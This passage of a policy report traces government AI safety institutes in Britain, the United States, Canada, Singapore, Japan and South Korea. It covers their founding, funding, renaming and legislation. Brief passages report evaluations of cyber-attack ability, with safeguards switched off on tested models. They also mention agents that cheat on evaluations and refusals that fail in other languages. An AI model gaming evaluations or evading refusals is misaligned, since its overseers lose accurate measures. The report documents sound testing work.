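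Voluntary access has had advantages. The taskforce assembled a team in weeks, whereas a bill would have taken at least months and would have had to define tests that nobody had yet agreed on. Companies may also share more with researchers who cannot fine them. The institute survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister without a law to protect it, which suggests that its usefulness to ministers has so far given it some protection. But these advantages help little if a company refuses access. At the Liaison Committee, the MP Liam Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company, and asked Burnham whether the laboratories would accept his principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to them directly and that some of them thought intervention was needed.

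The government is ready to legislate on related subjects. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raises fines for firms that don't comply. For frontier models, Burnham's third principle is that independent experts would check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. But on 30 November he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in evaluating their models.

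## How the United States placed its institute in a standards agency

The Biden administration announced its own AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. It gave the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rather than to a new team inside a ministry. NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, studies measurement and helps industries agree on voluntary standards. It had published an influential framework for managing AI risks earlier that year, and companies were used to working with it. But the agency was short of money, and its reputation rested on a kind of careful measurement that was not yet possible in AI safety.

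### The announcement and the House letter

Two days before the announcement, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned work on AI to many federal agencies. Rep. Foushee's office, in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), credited the order with establishing the institute. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* instead describes the institute as the Commerce Department's way to carry out tasks the order had given the department. MeriTalk's version fits later events better, because the institute stayed open after the next president revoked the order. Congress had passed no law to create the institute.

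The institute's founding tasks were broad. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and work on privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The institute would also work with similar bodies abroad, such as Britain's, and pay outside researchers to study AI safety. Congress objected to how NIST looked for those researchers.

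On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the group. They praised NIST's earlier work on AI but said the state of AI safety research made its new role difficult. They wrote that the field's findings "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They also saw significant disagreement about its scope, taxonomies and definitions. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they feared that grants would fund research that does little to reduce risks, evaluation methods that lack validity, and results hidden by corporate secrecy.

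According to a press report from that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, the dispute started with a briefing on 2 November, when NIST staff told the committee's staff that the agency intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or a public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public session on 17 November and at a congressional briefing on 11 December. Two people with knowledge of the matter said one of the groups was the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose senior staff had contributed extensively to Biden's order. The lawmakers named neither group, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review.

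RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics argued that the foundation's circle gave too much weight to catastrophic risks, and that its ties to AI companies could distract regulators from harms already happening. One AI policy professional told the reporter that the committee cared about measurement science and that existential risk researchers had no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined the British taskforce that autumn, welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress was beginning to see how much measurement matters.

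A NIST spokesperson replied through the press that the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The spokesperson said NIST "maintains scientific independence in all of its work" and would be open about how it carried out the order. This answered the complaint about procedure but not the harder one, about whether there was enough good research to fund.

The lawmakers had a point, since the field had no authoritative journal and no accepted definition of its subject. "Self-referential" was also fair, because the community was small and cited its own work, although any new field does this for a while. The charge of secrecy applies better to the companies, which own the models, than to researchers who post their work online for anyone to criticize.

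None of the six asked NIST to give up the institute. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", and that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. A standards agency can follow that advice more easily than a government that wants to know what a model can do before its release next month. NIST had to choose between funding weak research, waiting for better research, and helping to produce it. The institute mostly did the last, by hiring its own experts.

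### Setting up in 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's first leaders on 7 February 2024. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO* describes the director, Elizabeth Kelly, as an adviser at the White House's National Economic Council and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, as an AI official at NIST. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records that Raimondo added five more people in April. Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became head of AI safety. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer, Rob Reich senior adviser and Mark Latonero head of international engagement.

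Christiano thus helped with both governments' first attempts at the same job, which shows how few people either could call on. But the American institute's recruits had more varied backgrounds than the British institute's did at first. Its director knew the White House, and Tabassi knew how NIST makes standards, which people do not learn by working at a frontier laboratory.

The day after naming Kelly and Tabassi, Raimondo announced a consortium of AI developers, users, universities and government bodies (Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes both announcements). The Commerce Department reported that it had about 280 members by the order's first anniversary. It met in person for the first time that December, at the University of Maryland. NIST also brings interested parties together to reach agreement on other subjects. The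 consortium partly made up for the field's lack of a professional society, but companies could help write the methods that would later be used to test them.

Money was tighter than in Britain. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year. That is less than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. The institute got additional money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better technology in federal agencies. *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024) reports that a July 2024 round gave the Commerce and Energy departments $13.8 million between them.

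In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their main new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like the British ones. Under them, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment late that year. The institute also issued two drafts of guidelines on managing misuse risks and began work on agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (NIST lists these releases).

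The institute turned to other parts of government for knowledge that neither its staff nor the consortium had. In November 2024 it set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members would develop tests together and attack models to find weaknesses in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, among other areas. Some staff at a nuclear laboratory know which answers about enrichment are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret, so an academic department of AI safety could hardly have replaced these partners even if one had existed.

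### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and Kelly left the following month. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that the institute's staff were expecting dismissals at the end of February and that AI legislation had stalled in Congress. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Officials at one stage planned to keep "safety" in the name, as that title indicates. An early draft of their press release also kept most of the institute's responsibilities, including its work abroad, although the institute had not taken part in the Paris AI summit that February.

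By then the institute had support in both parties, partly because of China. On 23 May 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in understanding and predicting Chinese progress (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). Four days later Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, said at an awards ceremony that there needed to be a place to check whether a model was safe. He added, "And we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

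On 3 June Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure under the government's national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

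The task lists support both readings. The founding tasks in the table come from Akin Gump, MeriTalk and Rep. Foushee's office, and the later ones come from Lutnick's statement.

| Subject | Founding tasks, late 2023 | Tasks from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help with industry's voluntary standards |
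| Testing models | Best practices for evaluating and reducing risks; test environments for researchers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication, including watermarks | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Ways to reduce algorithmic discrimination | Not listed |
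| Privacy | Support for privacy-preserving AI | Not listed |
| Outside research | Grants for AI safety research; a setting in which researchers share information | Collaborative research with industry |
| Foreign AI | Not listed | Comparisons of American and adversary systems; study of their spread; searches for backdoors and malign influence |
| Other federal agencies | Not listed | Joint tests and methods with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
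| Other governments | Cooperation with similar institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; American dominance of international standards |

The change went further than the British one. Peter Kyle had ruled out work on bias that the British institute was barely doing, whereas the American list dropped founding tasks on discrimination, privacy and watermarks. It also gave the center a role in trade policy, arguing against other countries' rules for AI models. The most technical work survived. The institute had tested models under voluntary agreements and had worked with defence and energy agencies since 2024, so two of the new entries mainly described existing practice.

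The new list does not mention loss of human control. The word "demonstrable" may have been meant to exclude it, and the list mentions covert behaviour by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' products. But Christiano still held the title of head of AI safety in 2026, and the center's research blog has since covered agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem close to those he studied before joining the government.

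### Three leaders in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to lead the center, but the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Because the field grew up inside companies, many candidates with experience of frontier models come from a handful of firms, and a quarrel between the government and one of those firms can disqualify them. A professor with a long publication record would have been a less obvious target.

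Chris Fall took over that month. In May the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release, and it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match its new instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The Miami Herald reported that the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

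Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November the center still had none.

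### What the center could publish

Public reports had been one of the clearest ways the center served researchers outside government. Under its second name, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and a report on a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published between the two, found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release but trailed the leading American models.

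On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

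The case for secrecy was stronger than in 2023 because models had become much better at breaking into networks. But a blanket pause also holds back results that carry little danger, such as how well a model's safeguards work or how it compares with competing models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for openness in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise is critical, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked that the center publish "to the extent possible". Making findings available to later researchers is part of what a journal does, and the field had few places to publish such work.

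The center published two reports in July despite the pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, covered another Chinese model. The center found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. The center judged its general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. On 23 July, the center published a joint test of another Chinese model with the British institute. The instruction may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made exceptions for reports about rivals. Both reports fit the interest in China that had won the center support in Congress.

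Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, nonetheless thought the reports were missing something. In August Khanna wrote to Lutnick about news that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to research these. The letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked what justified the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the agreements from the website and the ban on publication, and whether future tests would cover disinformation. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. (The letter describes Fall first as having resigned and later as having been ousted. The Commerce Department called it a resignation.)

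The White House also would not publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models, although it reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies being tested therefore had access that independent researchers lacked. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

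### The test of Kimi K3

The joint test with Britain shows that the center, when it was free to publish, could warn companies about a model before its weights were public. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July, which would let anyone run the model on their own machines. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before that deadline.

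One of the testers' two main exercises was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable cyber models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

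For the second exercise, The Last Ones, the testers built a simulated company network of about 20 computers with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven.

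The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They noted that a real attack would probably be harder, because their test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the end. The safeguards did not stop the model from attempting such work. This matters more for an open-weight model than for one a company hosts, because users who run the model themselves can remove its protections.

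The report also places the models on a common scale of cyber ability, using a statistical method that schools use to compare pupils who have sat different tests. An increase of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that would solve a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because the testers could estimate it from only one benchmark.

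These are careful measurements of the kind the House committee had demanded in 2023. The assessment states the number of tasks and attempts, gives error bars and lists the ways in which the test is easier than reality. Outside researchers can repeat the public benchmark. The comparison also depended on access to closed American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. They presumably needed the companies' help for that. A university group could have run ExploitBench on Kimi K3, but would have had more trouble producing the results for the American models.

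### A third name and a line to the White House

The center's tests, though good, appear to have had little effect on what happened to the models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, although Anthropic later regained permission to offer them. Transformer attributes these decisions to a contest among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and a former AI adviser. The center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities and later met Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer also notes that safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American center with none. That comparison may be unfair to the center, because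 it could have reported its findings to the companies privately. Transformer is close to one side of the argument over how much AI safety matters, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Over the autumn the center moved closer to the people who had made those decisions. The news site The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would explain why Budd addressed the June letter to them and only copied it to Lutnick. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

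By then the body had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general and made that usage official in late September (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). A "Super Intelligence Force" and Jay Clayton's appointment to coordinate federal AI policy followed in early October. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that State Department staff had to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

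The third name is therefore less informative about the center than the second was. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's June 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change to the list is that the center now works with "NIST staff" instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory specifically.

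The center's reporting line may matter more. In the Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan technical experts in such posts. Others said that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

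The hopeful view has some merit. The center's main weakness in the summer was that decision-makers could ignore it, and a technical adviser nearby is harder to ignore than one in another department. Closeness to the prime minister helped the British institute too, but its directors' letter became public, and it regularly publishes results. If the American center advises the White House in private, outsiders cannot tell whether its advice was good or whether anyone changed it. The money had also not come by November, when the Associated Press still gave the center's allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

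### Bills to make the center permanent

Some members of Congress wanted to protect the center from this kind of rearrangement by writing it into law. Their main bill was H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the six people who signed the 2023 letter to NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in late June 2026, according to the committee's Republicans. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, a new name with the same initials as CAISI.

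Members were more uncertain than divided about funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had allowed for 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the center needed. Transformer explains that a procedural ceiling was also an obstacle to a larger figure. For a similar reason, Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have lifted the bill's cap on the number of technical experts.

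The committee did change the center's tasks, adding standards for agents, research on explaining how models work, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own. The British directors would write to Burnham about such systems five months later. Members who had complained in 2023 about the field's disputed scope were now using legislation to settle part of it. Lofgren and Valerie Foushee, who had also signed the letter, both offered amendments to the bill.

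At the same meeting the committee approved measures that would help universities. The CREATE AI Act, also approved by 29 to none, would make permanent a national resource that gives researchers and students computing power and data. Obernolte worried that without it only large companies could do advanced AI research. Another bill would have the National Science Foundation fund fellowships and training in how to build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI. If Congress passes these bills, some of the academic infrastructure that was missing in 2023 will arrive after the government institute, and partly through the same committee.

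A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would then license private organizations to audit frontier models. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but could reject its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found this override too broad, and Transformer judged that it had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

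H.R. 9363 calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, but a security department might publish even less than NIST does. NIST's advantage in 2023 was that it looked neutral, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

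A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the center or rewrite its tasks by press release, but it would not guarantee funding. An authorization only sets a spending limit, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much to provide within it. House members had asked those committees in April to fund NIST and the center fully in 2027, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The full House, the Senate and the president would still have to approve H.R. 9363 after the committee's vote. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

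## How Canada, Singapore and others used laboratories they already had

Several governments avoided the recruitment problem that Ian Hogarth faced in London by giving the work to existing laboratories. Singapore chose a university research centre, and Canada divided the work among a ministry, a government laboratory and a charity that funds academics. None of these organizations was founded to study AI safety, but their staff knew neighbouring subjects such as privacy, computer security and machine learning. Most of the journals and jobs open to AI safety researchers still came from those fields.

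*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an early guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave of technical government bodies and compares them with looser equivalents in Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. Araujo (2024), the lead author, warned that the study was a simplified snapshot that might soon be out of date. It soon was, because Canada launched its institute a month after publication and France announced a new one within a few months. Two of the three first-wave institutes have since changed their names.

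### A university centre in Singapore

The Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 at Nanyang Technological University. The National Research Foundation paid for it together with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency in charge of the digital economy. The centre worked on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data while keeping it private and ways to check and explain how an AI system performs (IMDA, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*). On 22 May 2024, IMDA gave the centre a second role as the national AI safety institute (Nanyang Technological University, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). More than twenty countries affirmed the role of such institutes at an AI summit in Seoul that week, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Singapore could join them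 at once because it already had a building, a budget and a staff.

IMDA has overall responsibility for the Singapore AI Safety Institute. It develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad, while the centre does the technical work in partnership with it. In practice, a government agency sets the agenda for a university laboratory, where most of the researchers are presumably university employees. The institute has no act of Parliament of its own, unlike IMDA, which is a statutory board (a public body with its own act). IMDA created the institute by designating the centre and could presumably designate another organization later.

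Singapore's AI safety institute is probably much smaller than its reported funding suggests. A table of institutes by the Centre for Future Generations lists Singapore's set-up funding as US$37 million. This is the S$50 million grant that the Digital Trust Centre has drawn on since October 2022, more than a year before any government had an AI safety institute. The grant also pays for general research on trust technologies, products that academics develop with companies, and a "sandbox" in which businesses can try out ways of sharing data. The centre is meant to train 100 researchers in digital trust as well, so only part of the S$50 million can have gone to AI safety.

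Singapore's institute specializes in testing models in several languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Malay or Tamil, and an English test would miss this. The institute translated local safety benchmarks with Japan's institute, and examined with Canada's whether a language model grades other models' answers consistently across languages. It also worked with several institutes to test agents in different languages, using an open-source tool called Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI company). A joint study with South Korea's institute tested whether agents leak data during routine office tasks. Researchers can do much of this work on public models, which suits a university group without privileged access to the AI laboratories.

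The institute's work has changed since 2024. The Digital Trust Centre listed four initial areas of interest: testing and evaluation, the design and deployment of safe models, content assurance (checking where AI-generated material comes from) and governance. The institute now lists its core areas as technical testing, studies of societal impact and international partnerships, with no separate heading for content assurance. The impact studies cover emotional dependence on AI systems and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking.

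Singapore's government has kept some of the most important functions for itself. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI systems. Officials need some idea of what makes a test competent before they can accredit a firm, so the scheme could help to establish the agreed methods that the field lacks. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate the company's models, in a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Companies seem to prefer making such promises to governments, although a university centre can evaluate a model as well as a ministry can.

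### A ministry, a charity and three institutes in Canada

Canada had more academic talent to draw on than Singapore. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, traces the ideas behind today's systems through Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who all built research groups at Canadian universities. Three national AI institutes developed around such groups: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with government funding, pays for research chairs at all three. The institutes were strong in machine learning, but few of their members were known mainly for work on AI safety.

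Canada promised C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, describes how the institute works. The ministry houses a small office that coordinates policy and deals with other countries. The National Research Council, the federal government's own laboratory, carries out research projects the government chooses. By late 2025 it had started 13, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents. CIFAR runs a second research stream, in which academics propose the projects.

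CIFAR's stream received C$27 million, slightly more than half of the original sum. The agreement, listed in the ministry's *Grants and Contributions*, runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Its expected results include knowledge that helps policymakers, collaboration between institutions, and the training and retention of skilled researchers. The government was therefore paying for academic infrastructure as well as policy-relevant knowledge. The programme's co-directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that they wanted to build a community of AI safety specialists, which implies that Canada did not yet have a large one.

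Academics have much more say over the agenda in Canada than in Britain. The co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist in Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal. They and nine others make up the research council that advises CIFAR. Six of the eleven members listed in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) are university professors, and the rest work for CIFAR, the National Research Council or one of the three AI institutes. None of them represents an AI company or an intelligence service, whereas the British taskforce's first board drew heavily on people from national security.

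Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, reports that the programme took its initial priorities from Bengio's international scientific report. The British institute, a government unit in London, was the secretariat for that report, so it helped to organize the document from which Canadian professors chose their first subjects.

The first ten grants went out in June 2025. Each was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The professors stayed in their university posts, so the institute could add people without matching frontier laboratory salaries. All ten projects included a holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post that CIFAR already funded. Sheila McIlraith, a member of the research council, also led one of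 the projects. Research funders normally keep applicants away from decisions on their own proposals, and nothing suggests that CIFAR did otherwise. But a larger field would have given CIFAR more advisers and applicants to choose from.

Larger grants followed in November 2025, when two research networks received C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). One is working on fake evidence in the courts and the other on models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others. These two grants and the first ten make up the C$2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports the programme awarded in its first year. In February 2026, four alignment projects received C$165,000 each. In March, CIFAR gave over C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical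 challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

These awards add up to a little over C$4 million, or roughly 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million, nearly a third of the way through the agreement. The agreement presumably also pays for staff and events, so the awards understate what the programme has spent. Even so, the programme is moving at the pace of ordinary academic funding. The British taskforce put together its first team in weeks, while CIFAR took about seven months to name its first grant holders, and the postdoctoral researchers would have started after that.

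This approach helps by bringing in people with well-tested methods from other fields. For example, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes an alignment project in which Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary tests never observe a failure. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore leave open a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which could mean 30,000 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. Statisticians have more efficient tools for estimating rare events, but people who test language models seldom use them. Jiang did not need experience at a frontier laboratory to see this problem, and intends to apply these tools to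 it.

Canada also defines AI safety more broadly than the British institute now does. Its research programme covers bias, discrimination and disinformation as well as cybersecurity and loss of human control. Nine months after Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias at the British institute, CIFAR was funding a network on dialect bias. The co-directors told Lowey that they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave human extinction until later. But one of the first grants went to Bengio to develop a guardrail that monitors AI agents, so the division was never strict. The alignment projects of 2026, which belong to an international funding coalition led by the British institute, moved the programme further toward that institute's narrower definition.

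Testing frontier models was the weakest part of the plan. When the institute opened, a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access to systems before release. A year later, the institute had a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, Canada's leading developer of language models. It had also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests with other institutes and published a research agenda on AI-generated content with Australia. Its first blog post advises evaluators on what information to share about their tests. The advice is useful because the field has no settled standards for reporting results, but the ministry's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* dates the post to 8 July 2026, 20 months after the launch.

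Universities and the three AI institutes have produced more public work. The first year's work included a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models. Mila set up a studio to study the risks of companion chatbots. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes how Amii, in Edmonton, built a five-person safety team after the national institute's launch. The team has a programme lead, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow, and studies vulnerabilities in frontier models. In this case, the government institute came before the academic group and seems to have encouraged it to form.

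In June 2026 Canada's new national strategy promised to expand the institute's ability "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy set aside C$50 million for the institute, presumably on top of the C$50 million from 2024, and promised funding for about 70 more CIFAR chairs. In October, Canada and Britain renewed a research partnership from 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes it as combining Canadian strength in AI research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. That is a fair summary, since Britain had hired people who had worked on frontier models and learned to test them, while Canada had paid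 professors to do research.

### State agencies, a federation and a hub

Japan's institute was the first to follow the British and American ones. Tech Policy Press dates it to February 2024, three months after them. Its host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that runs national examinations for computing professionals and works on cybersecurity. In September 2024 the institute published two guides, one on what to examine in a safety evaluation and the other on how to attack an AI system to find its faults. Such guides suit an agency that already writes guidance for industry, and companies can use them without giving the government access to anything.

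South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory that had done telecommunications research for decades. The laboratory could supply engineers and administration, much as the university does in Singapore. South Korea then went further than the other countries by passing a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and authorizes the science minister to run an AI safety institute. This gives the institute some legal protection, which the British and American institutes have not had, but the protection is limited because the law does not require the minister to run one.

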